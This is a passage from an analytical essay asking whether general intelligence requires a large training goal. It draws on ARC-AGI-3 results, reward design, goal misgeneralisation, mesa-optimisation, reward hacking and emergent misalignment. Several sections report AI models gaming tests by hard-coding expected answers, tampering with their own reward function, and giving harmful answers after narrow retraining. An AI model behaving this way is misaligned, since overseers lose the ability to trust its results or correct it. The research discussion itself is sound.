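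*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) further supports the idea that training brings out existing knowledge. Its experiments rewarded models for good answers to ordinary chat requests, as judged by another model. This improved the models' performance in maths and code nearly as much as training on maths did. Ordinary chat is unlikely to teach much maths, so the models probably knew it already and became better at using it.

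### What games and coding tasks add

Games give a stricter test because they seem further from the abilities researchers measure afterwards. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that training a model on simple arcade games such as Snake improved its performance on unseen Atari games and on reasoning about images. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave 3,100 reasoning problems to their game-trained model and to copies trained on maths or code. The original model got 56.0% right, the code copy 59.0%, the maths copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%.

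The small lead of training on games over training on maths may not be reliable. Its published interval, 0.4 to 2.0 points, accounts for chance in the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs. The reasoning problems also included games, and the changes on competition maths and software engineering were inconclusive. The larger gain over the original model is better evidence that training on games can improve other kinds of reasoning.

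A model rewarded only for winning a game gets the same reward whether it wins by general reasoning or by a trick that works only in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) therefore adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to be useful elsewhere, and reports substantial improvements in maths, general reasoning and code. Developers can use this kind of reward to encourage broader abilities while training on a narrow task, but they have to decide what broad reasoning looks like.

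In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the model Kimi K2.7 Code trained on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on six outside benchmarks. On one benchmark, which required building software over several hours, much longer than any training task, the model improved from completing 1 of 20 tasks to completing 5. This 20-point gain represents only four more completed tasks. The paper concludes that the model mostly had the necessary knowledge already and learned a way of finishing work.

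These results count against the word "only" in premise 2. Training a model on one task can improve its performance on others that were never rewarded, at least when they use similar skills. But every model in these studies had already learned from an enormous range of text. A defender of the size requirement can say that the general ability came from that earlier, larger objective, and that the later reward only taught the model to use it. To rule this out, researchers would have to train a system from scratch on one narrow task and get similar breadth, which none of these experiments did.

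### ARC-AGI-3

Most of these benchmarks cover subjects that people write about a great deal. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to test how well a system learns something new. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning and then win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and acquiring goals among the abilities that the designers wanted the games to require. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

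The score depends on both whether a system succeeds and how many actions it takes. The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If the baseline is $h$ and the AI takes $a$ actions, it scores $(h/a)^2$, up to a maximum of 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A system with a total of 62.7% could therefore have solved every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or matched the baseline on some levels and failed others.

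Scores from the Foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, rose very quickly during 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch in March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, in July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in September | 62.7% |

The launch score comes from The Decoder's report on the benchmark, the next three from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the Opus 5 score from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the last score, along with a much higher 99.9% from a different set-up. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse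 earlier work.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different set-ups, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With similar settings, Sol reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI called this a tripling, so its starting figure was probably not the official 7.8%. Memory makes a large difference to these results. With the fuller set-up, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

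Chollet accepts settings like these if they are available to every user and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. By that standard, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with a good memory, and 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with earlier models. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

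The games may have become more familiar to models since their release. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warns that developers' training data had come to target earlier versions. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The Decoder notes that this pattern fits training on the type of puzzle, though the pattern can't show what data Anthropic used.

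Astra could have benefited from similar practice, though a little evidence suggests its improvement is broader. In Craftax, a long survival game, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol earned 15.8% of the maximum reward at its best settings, while Astra earned 51.4%. But they ran Astra for only one episode, and because Craftax is also public, Astra could have practiced on it.

If ARC-AGI-3 does measure general ability, a system with suitably broad training can now infer the aims of unfamiliar games and learn to achieve them efficiently. This is consistent with the requirement that the goal be large, if "large" means that training covers many tasks. It doesn't test that requirement, though, because Astra's training combined text prediction with reinforcement learning, and the scores don't separate their effects. A pebble collector that learned from scratch in a rich enough world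 might do as well, but nobody has trained one that could take the test.

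## Systems whose learning and behaviour are driven by different goals

Premise 1 of the argument for the size requirement is that a learner's final goal supplies its learning signal. The LessWrong essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric a system learns from, such as reward, from the target states it acts to reach, such as eating an ice cream. This distinction is much like the one between training objective and learned goal. If the success metric and target states can differ, a system could become generally intelligent under a large success metric and still act on a small goal.

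A system's learning and behaviour can be driven by different goals in at least four ways. Designers may choose a reward because it helps the system learn, or they may do the learning for the system. Training may leave a system with a goal that nobody rewarded, and some systems get their goal from an instruction.

### Rewards chosen for what they teach

Designers usually reward an agent for doing what they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether a different reward might get them more of it. They distinguish fitness, $F$, which scores an agent's whole life, from reward, $r$, which the agent learns from at each step. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

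$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Here $h_r$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward $r$, and the average is over all the environments the agent might face. The definition does not require $r^*$ to resemble $F$.

In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. Each meal added one point of fitness. In the harder version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain any fitness during that time.

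Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 possible rewards. The best one gave the agent −0.05 at most steps when it was hungry, but only −0.01 if a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty and began eating regularly as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based only on fitness didn't start learning that boxes were worth opening until food appeared.

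This is a simple form of curiosity reward, which an agent gets for exploring or trying new things whether or not they help with its task. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. But the best reward need not involve curiosity. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents gained fitness only from eating but could not eat while thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents with too strong an aversion to thirst drank so much that they rarely ate.

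Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain these gains by the agent's limitations. They put an agent in a grid with three corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could not see a worm until it reached it, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. The best reward they found gave 0.147 for having just eaten and up to 0.989 for novelty. The novelty part was $0.989\,(1 - 1/c)$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. These are the average numbers of steps each agent took to find a worm:

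| Agent | Steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | About 116,000 |
| Acting at random | About 170 |
| Rewarded for eating and novelty | 13 |
| With a memory of where it has looked | 9 |

An agent that cared mostly about novelty therefore ate thousands of times as many worms as one that cared only about worms. In another version, the agent could see the worm but planned only a few moves ahead. A reward that differed from the designer's goal helped there too, until the agent could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never need such a reward. All real learners have limits, so the gap between the two goals still matters in practice.

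Reward still drives both learning and action in these experiments, because the agents act on their estimates of future reward. The experiments therefore don't refute premise 1 if an agent's "final goal" means its reward. But then only the reward has to meet the size requirement, and the designer's goal could be as small as eating worms. The search for the best reward was also a kind of learning, and counting meals was enough to select a reward for opening boxes. This fits the earlier objection to premise 3, that a small goal can favour broader abilities in the right environment.

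### Developers as the source of learning pressure

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, we would still call him intelligent. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. A released system can be fixed software, and the rewards used to train it play no part in how it runs.

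Suppose a company has a thousand delivery robots. It collects records of all their journeys, trains a new version of their software on those records, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet. The robots receive no points for parcels while they are on the street. The company's measurements drive the learning, while each robot's actions depend on the version it is running and the parcel it is carrying. The title of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* suggests that the people building a system may be the ones trying to get a high reward.

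Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He thinks a collection of AI services that build other services could have this ability without any single agent having it. One of those services might translate better than any person, yet aim only to translate the passage it is given. He accepts that human-like learning may be essential to developing general intelligence, but argues that open-ended learning can produce skills that a system then applies to bounded tasks. On this view, the requirement for a large goal could apply to the development process as a whole, which has to serve many purposes, but not to the individual services it produces.

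A system can remain generally intelligent after reward has stopped changing its parameters. General intelligence, in the sense used here, includes learning to solve new problems, and a system with fixed parameters can still learn within a task from what it observes and remembers. Language models do this when they work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Premise 1 is more plausible for agents that never stop learning. *Two notions of a goal* argues that such an agent must keep choosing between what it already knows to be good and what might be better. Comparing them requires a common measure of value, so the agent's success metric also affects what it does next. Even then, the metric differs from the target states. Someone deciding whether to try a new flavour of ice cream may be guided by how rewarding they expect it to be, but they are trying to get the ice cream.

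### Learned goals that nobody rewarded

The training objective and the learned goal can also differ without anyone intending it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

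They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. To define it exactly, they compare two explanations of a sequence of actions $\tau$. In the first, an agent is pursuing some reward $R$. In the second, a device is following some fixed rule $d$ that aims at nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

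The two $\eta$ terms are the prior probabilities of each reward and each rule. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment, and the first explanation makes its actions more probable on average, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere. The calculation is intractable for large systems, and its result depends on which goals and rules one considers plausible to begin with.

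A further test in CoinRun compared the agent's two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic valued most. The critic, which helped to supply the learning signal, therefore favoured the wall, while the actor went right, and neither pursued the coin, the only source of reward.

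An instrumental goal can also become the learned goal. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

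The learning method, as well as the reward, affects which goal an agent learns. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a different algorithm learned to go for the coin after training on the same kind of levels, with the coin always at the right. It kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, but received no reward information there. The original reward was therefore compatible with either goal.

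A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more far-reaching possibility, which they called mesa-optimisation. Training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve something, and the aim of this search could differ from the training objective. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who plan for other things and use contraception. *Two notions of a goal* adds that the success metric people learn from also differs from evolution's, because their brains have their own reward signals. If an artificial system contained such an inner learner, "the goal behind its learning" would be ambiguous, because there would be two learning processes. The CoinRun experiments do not show that mesa-optimisation happens, since, as Langosco and colleagues note, an agent can have the wrong goal without carrying out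 any search.

These cases contradict premise 1, but they weaken the size requirement less. In CoinRun, the goals "go right" and "get the coin" differ in content, but neither is clearly larger. Both required the same dodging and jumping in the training levels, so an agent rewarded for going right could have learned much the same skills.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues in general for separating reward from the learned goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising litter and picking it up. If the robot's decisions have never involved the button, training has not strengthened any tendency to seek it. If the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have a reason not to press it, since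 doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up litter.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Theorems show that some learning methods eventually reach the best policy for a given reward, but they apply to agents that explore thoroughly, and an agent in the real world cannot safely try everything.

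Turner later limited the essay's claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a world model. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. He is certainly right about some designs. A planner that scores outcomes by predicted reward will pursue reward, because its designers made reward its goal.

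Turner argues in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is satisfying a task in an unintended way, as when a model asked to write a function just writes in the answers that the tests expect. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Language models often did the first in 2025, but he does not take this as evidence of the second. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

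Tampering was rare in this result, but a model could also pursue reward by choosing ordinary actions because they score well. Turner acknowledges that nobody can yet test reliably for that motive. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may mean only that it wants to do the task well, or it may be seeking reward as a means to something else. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* adds that a model gaming a task doesn't show that its training reward was flawed, since training a model to be eager to please might have the same effect. One commenter on Turner's follow-up doubted that his distinction was natural, because some cases seem to fit both descriptions.

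Turner now thinks models could come to pursue reward more easily than he thought in 2022. He argued then that a system would learn to value other things before it knew what reward was. But language models encounter text about reward before reward-based training begins, so they may already be reasoning about it by then, and the training could make them do so more. He still predicts that ordinary training won't make a model reliably choose reward over completing its task.

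In a separate comment, TurnTrout describes a model as aiming at something like passing the tests, while reward changes the model. If this is correct, learning and action have different goals in these models too. If gwern is right, premise 1 holds for them. The behaviour observed so far fits TurnTrout's view somewhat better but does not rule out gwern's.

### Agents that take their goal from an instruction

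Under the earlier definition, a system is generally intelligent if it can make progress towards almost any goal it is given. This can't include every possible goal, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, so the definition makes sense only for the kinds of goals that someone might actually set, which have much structure in common.

Developers can train an agent to have this ability by giving it many instructions and scoring how well it carries them out. The training objective is then

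$$J(\theta) = \sum_g p(g)\,R_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's parameters, $p(g)$ is how often instruction $g$ comes up in training, and $R_g(\theta)$ is the expected score for carrying it out. The whole sum drives learning, but only one $g$ at a time drives action. The sum may cover thousands of unrelated tasks when the current instruction is to make one paperclip. This is the clearest case of a generally capable system acting on a small goal, and it is also the kind of agent that the theorem of Richens and colleagues describes.

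It is less clear what such an agent's final goal is. It may have a single lasting goal of carrying out its instructions, with making the paperclip only a means to that goal. Or it may pursue each instruction for its own sake and have no goal that lasts beyond it. The agent would behave differently in the two cases if it could influence its later instructions. Suppose it can lower its chance of success now by one percentage point to raise its chance on each of the next 100 instructions from 80% to 90%. If it has the lasting goal, it should accept, because it gives up 0.01 expected successes and gains 10. If it cares only about the current instruction, it should refuse.

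Training that scores each instruction separately, and gives the agent no influence over the next one, gives both of these agents the same scores, so it cannot determine which one will result. If the agent has no lasting final goal, the size requirement as stated cannot be true of it, however intelligent it is. If its lasting goal is to follow instructions, it may meet the requirement, because that goal covers as many tasks as its instructions do.

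### Whether broad training leaves a broad goal

The best reply to these four cases is that a goal formed under broad training may still reflect that breadth. CoinRun gives some support for this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test, even though an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training, the trained agent pursued it anywhere in the level.

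However, the original training was already varied in other ways. The game automatically generated levels with different layouts, which made the agent skilful but did not teach it to pursue the coin. Only varying the coin's position helped with that. The agent's goal became more accurate, but getting the coin is no broader an aim than going right.

Training on many subjects could affect a system's goals in several ways. Turner's 2022 essay considers an agent that learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets. The agent might acquire a separate motive for each activity, which would make its goals about as varied as its training. But reward is one of the few things the two activities have in common, so training on both might strengthen a motive to seek reward more than either of the separate motives. In that case, broader training would make the agent's goals less varied. A system that already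 had an unrelated goal might also do well in training because success served that goal, and its final goal would then not have to reflect the training at all.

The size requirement therefore applies first to the training objective. If premises 2 and 3 were true, a generally intelligent learner would have needed a large training objective, whatever it went on to pursue. To conclude the same about its final goal, we would also have to assume that the learned goal is at least as large as the training objective, in whatever sense of "large" premise 3 requires. This may be true of an agent whose lasting goal is to follow any instruction, or of one with many separate motives, but broad training does not guarantee it.

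## Replacing the goal after general ability has been learned

Developers might avoid the size requirement by training a system in two stages. They would first train it on a large objective, such as predicting all kinds of text, until it became generally intelligent, and then give it a small goal, such as making paperclips. If the system kept its abilities, it would be a generally intelligent paperclip maximiser.

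The size requirement would then be only that a system that became generally intelligent by learning must have learned under a large objective at some point in its training. An observer might not be able to infer anything about the system's present goal from that. But the two-stage route works only if the system keeps its ability after the change and the new goal really replaces whatever the system pursued before.

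### Armstrong's recipes for giving an AI a goal

Armstrong argues in *General purpose intelligence* that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals. An early draft of *General purpose intelligence* went further, claiming that "we can build them with any goal". The argument consists mostly of recipes, including these:

- Replace the utility function in a planner with separate parts.
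- Start from a human goal. If any person has ever had a goal, builders could probably give an AI a similar one, perhaps by copying a human brain in software. They could then use rewards to push the goal further than any person has taken it.
- Make one component work for another. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Builders could combine a capable component that wants above all to survive with a simple one that measures progress towards the chosen goal and threatens to erase the capable one if progress stops.
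- Use an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level agent with any goal could ask what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that served its goal best.

The oracle is the closest match to two-stage training. It could learn to predict under a very large objective, then be consulted by an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. Armstrong points out that anyone who thinks this is impossible must believe that agents would lose their general skill at prediction if their goals changed. Such a loss is hard to believe when the oracle is a separate component, but more plausible in a single network where the same parameters store both knowledge and behavioral tendencies.

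A defender of the size requirement can accept all of these recipes, because they either assume general intelligence already exists or take it from another source, such as a human brain. Armstrong doesn't try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but don't prove it. So the recipes support the training-history version of the requirement, but they don't show that retraining a real network would work.

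### From ten features to two

The ten-feature town shows what could happen to a system's knowledge after its goal shrinks. Suppose that training on goals about all ten features has given the delivery robot 40 numbers describing how the features behave, four for each. Its developers then retrain it on a goal that depends only on the bridge and the rain, for which it needs 8 of those numbers. The other 32 numbers could have different fates:

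- The robot keeps them. This is what we'd expect if its world model is separate from its goal. The robot now pursues a small goal, but it could switch to a goal about the library tomorrow without learning anything new.
- They decay. Suppose the robot at first predicts each unused feature correctly 90% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, and each round of retraining removes 1% of its remaining advantage over guessing. After 100 rounds it is right about 65% of the time, and after 500 it does little better than guessing. Its deliveries may go as well as ever, so developers who measure only deliveries won't notice.
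- They go out of date. Suppose each unused feature has a 10% chance every year of changing its pattern, as when the library changes its opening hours, and the robot keeps learning only about the bridge and the rain. After seven years, it will still have the right numbers for only about four of the eight unused features.

In these examples, the features don't affect each other. If features do affect each other, the robot could keep much of what it learned under a larger goal after switching to a small one.

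The robot's general intelligence also depends on whether it can still learn. If it forgot about the library but could relearn everything in a day, it would lose very little, much less than if it remembered all ten features but could never learn an eleventh.

### Instructions, habits and final goals

Retraining experiments change several things that people might call a goal. One is an instructed task, which is what someone tells a system to do on a particular occasion, such as taking a parcel to Mill Street. Another is a trained habit, which is a tendency that training has strengthened, such as turning left at the fountain. Neither has to be the system's final goal.

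Armstrong's informal test for whether an agent has a goal is whether it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The test helps distinguish goals from habits. If roadworks block the left turn at the fountain, a robot that only has the habit of turning there is stuck, while a robot with the goal of delivering parcels looks for another route. The test doesn't show whether the goal is final, because the robot might be delivering parcels only to earn reward. To find out, we'd have to see what it does when deliveries no longer earn reward.

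Instructed tasks are the easiest to replace. XLand's agents switched from one task to another in the middle of an episode with almost no loss of performance, but their parameters didn't change. Retraining does change a system's parameters, so it could damage the system's abilities and alter its other habits.

### How much ability survives

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how much a model forgets depends greatly on the training method. They retrained a three-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. When both methods reached the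 same skill at the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation had lost a good deal, most sharply after training on maths. This fits the losses that Huan and colleagues found after a model learned maths by imitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far retraining moves a model from its earlier behaviour on the new task. One measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

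$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the model gives answer $y$ before and after retraining. In one experiment, a small network had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and for an even digit any even answer counted as correct. Suppose that when the network sees a 4, it initially gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.4, every other even digit 0.1, and the odd digits 0.2 between them. There are many ways for it to become perfect:

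- It could drop the odd digits and keep the proportions among the even ones, so that 4 gets 0.5 and each of the others gets 0.125. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$.
- It could always answer 0, as it might if the example answers happened to use 0 for every even digit. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$.

Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions closer to the model's earlier behaviour because the model learns from its own attempts, which strengthens correct answers it was already likely to give. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which every answer is either right or wrong. How far the model's behaviour moves seems to affect forgetting more than the training method does, because a network that imitated answers chosen to keep it as close as possible to its earlier behaviour forgot even less than one trained on reward.

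In the digit experiment, distance accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about an earlier task with pictures of clothing. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Both figures come from the best predictor, a version of the formula that swaps the two models' roles. The proof uses the version above, which accounted for 93% of the variation in the digit experiment. Nobody yet knows why moving further while learning a new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

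The result is more encouraging for keeping ability than for replacing a goal, because the training that best preserves a model's abilities also keeps its behaviour close to what it was. Reinforcement learning does little to remove an old habit that doesn't lower the new reward. These experiments changed skills and habits, such as how a model answers maths questions, but didn't test whether answering correctly became a final goal.

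More recent evidence also suggests that much ability survives narrow retraining. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) retrained eight language models on each of 13 narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure computer code and incorrect financial advice. Average scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions changed by at most 1.7 percentage points in six models, but fell by 5.9 and 6.7 points in the other two. Ordinary tests of ability can miss some of the damage, since the share of coherent replies fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 points in one whose ability scores had risen slightly.

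### Losing the ability to learn

A network may also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The networks were tested only on pictures from the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower their scores. They reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks using standard methods did about as well as a much simpler linear network, or worse.

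This can happen even when the task doesn't change. In another experiment, a simulated ant earned reward for moving forwards quickly and efficiently. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, although its reward and surroundings were the same. Most of the units in its network had become inactive. A generally intelligent system that kept training on one small goal might therefore lose its ability to learn, even if it forgot nothing.

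Dohare and colleagues largely prevented this by resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units to random values at each step. In a system with a small goal, these resets could also erase knowledge that the goal doesn't use. For example, if the delivery robot's goal no longer involves the library, the units that store facts about the library may be among the least used. Resetting them might keep the robot able to learn about the library but erase what it already knew.

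It isn't clear how much of this applies to a general system whose goal changes only once. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. The image networks also changed tasks thousands of times, and a language model can still learn within a conversation after its parameters stop changing. But the experiments show that a system's knowledge and its ability to learn can change independently, so developers would have to check both after changing its goal.

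### Behaviour that comes back

Even if ability survives, the new goal might not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that after a little further training they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats learning from text as a way of compressing it. When a model has learned from two datasets and someone adds a small amount of new data, its fit to each of the old datasets gets worse in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

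$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is how much further the model's output moves away from that dataset. If pretraining used a trillion words and safety training used ten million, the new data would affect what the model learned from safety training 100,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining.

This seems to conflict with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older learning. However, Ji and colleagues' theory accounts for the amount of data but not its age, because it treats the model as if it learned from all the datasets together. It therefore leaves out the order of training, the most important factor when developers replace a goal.

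The experiments partly support the theory. Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews or safe replies, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, then trained the same models on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe examples. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples did better at first, but got worse faster before the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues think the decline slowed because the models were by then close to their pretrained behaviour. But the later examples trained the models directly towards negative or unsafe text, so the decline could also have slowed because the models had learned most of what those examples could teach.

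Another test compared training a later version of a model on an earlier version's replies with training the earlier version on the later one's. The loss was lower for the later version in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the two losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss also depends on how predictable each version's replies are.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory and suggests that the training examples most likely to bring back old behaviour are those whose answers differ most from the model's own predictions. If so, developers could reduce the problem by choosing examples carefully.

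These experiments tested trained habits, such as writing positive reviews and refusing unsafe requests, and none shows that a final goal would disappear in the same way. If a final goal could, a general system's small goal would probably be less durable than its general ability, because the goal would come from far less training. For example, if a company trained a general model to care only about parcels, a little unrelated training might weaken that goal and leave most of the model's intelligence in place.

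### Narrow retraining with broad effects

Retraining can also change much more than developers intend. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this effect across eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model behaved badly in a fraction $r$ of its replies before training and $r'$ afterwards, its score was

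$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5, because it had moved halfway to the worst possible rate. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Domingues and colleagues found almost no change when they trained models on good answers to the same prompts, so the content of the bad answers caused the shift, not retraining itself. But the model with the highest score had also lost the most ability, which may explain part of its result.

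The effect is less uniform than the original finding might suggest. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but it increased discrimination. The model that scored 0.001 has an unusual design, and the training may have adjusted too little of its network to have much effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

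Whether emergent misalignment counts as a change of goal depends partly on which of the competing explanations for it is right. One is that a model learns something like a villainous character from its pretraining text, and narrow training strengthens that character. If the character had lasting aims, strengthening it would come fairly close to giving the model a new final goal.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the narrow training data. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They found no such pattern when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. Presenting the same training content in a different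 format, such as code instead of advice, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. The −0.73 correlation is somewhat inflated because it comes from the layer of each network that gave the best result, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect was uneven across questions and that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict it. These results look more like a trained habit that spreads to similar situations than a new final goal. We would expect a final goal to affect a model's behaviour wherever that goal was relevant, even when a prompt looked nothing like the training data.

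The effect also seems fairly easy to reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first appeared to remove the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples had replies of different lengths. After correcting for length, the experimenters could still repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A habit could easily behave like this, though the result doesn't rule out a final goal that was just as easy to change.

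Emergent misalignment makes it harder to give a general system a small goal without changing anything else. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers have argued that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. If the same is true of harmless goals, developers would need to prevent a narrow change from spreading. Domingues and colleagues say that existing countermeasures reduce the effect but don't eliminate it, and that some leave a model that passes standard tests but still behaves badly in particular contexts.

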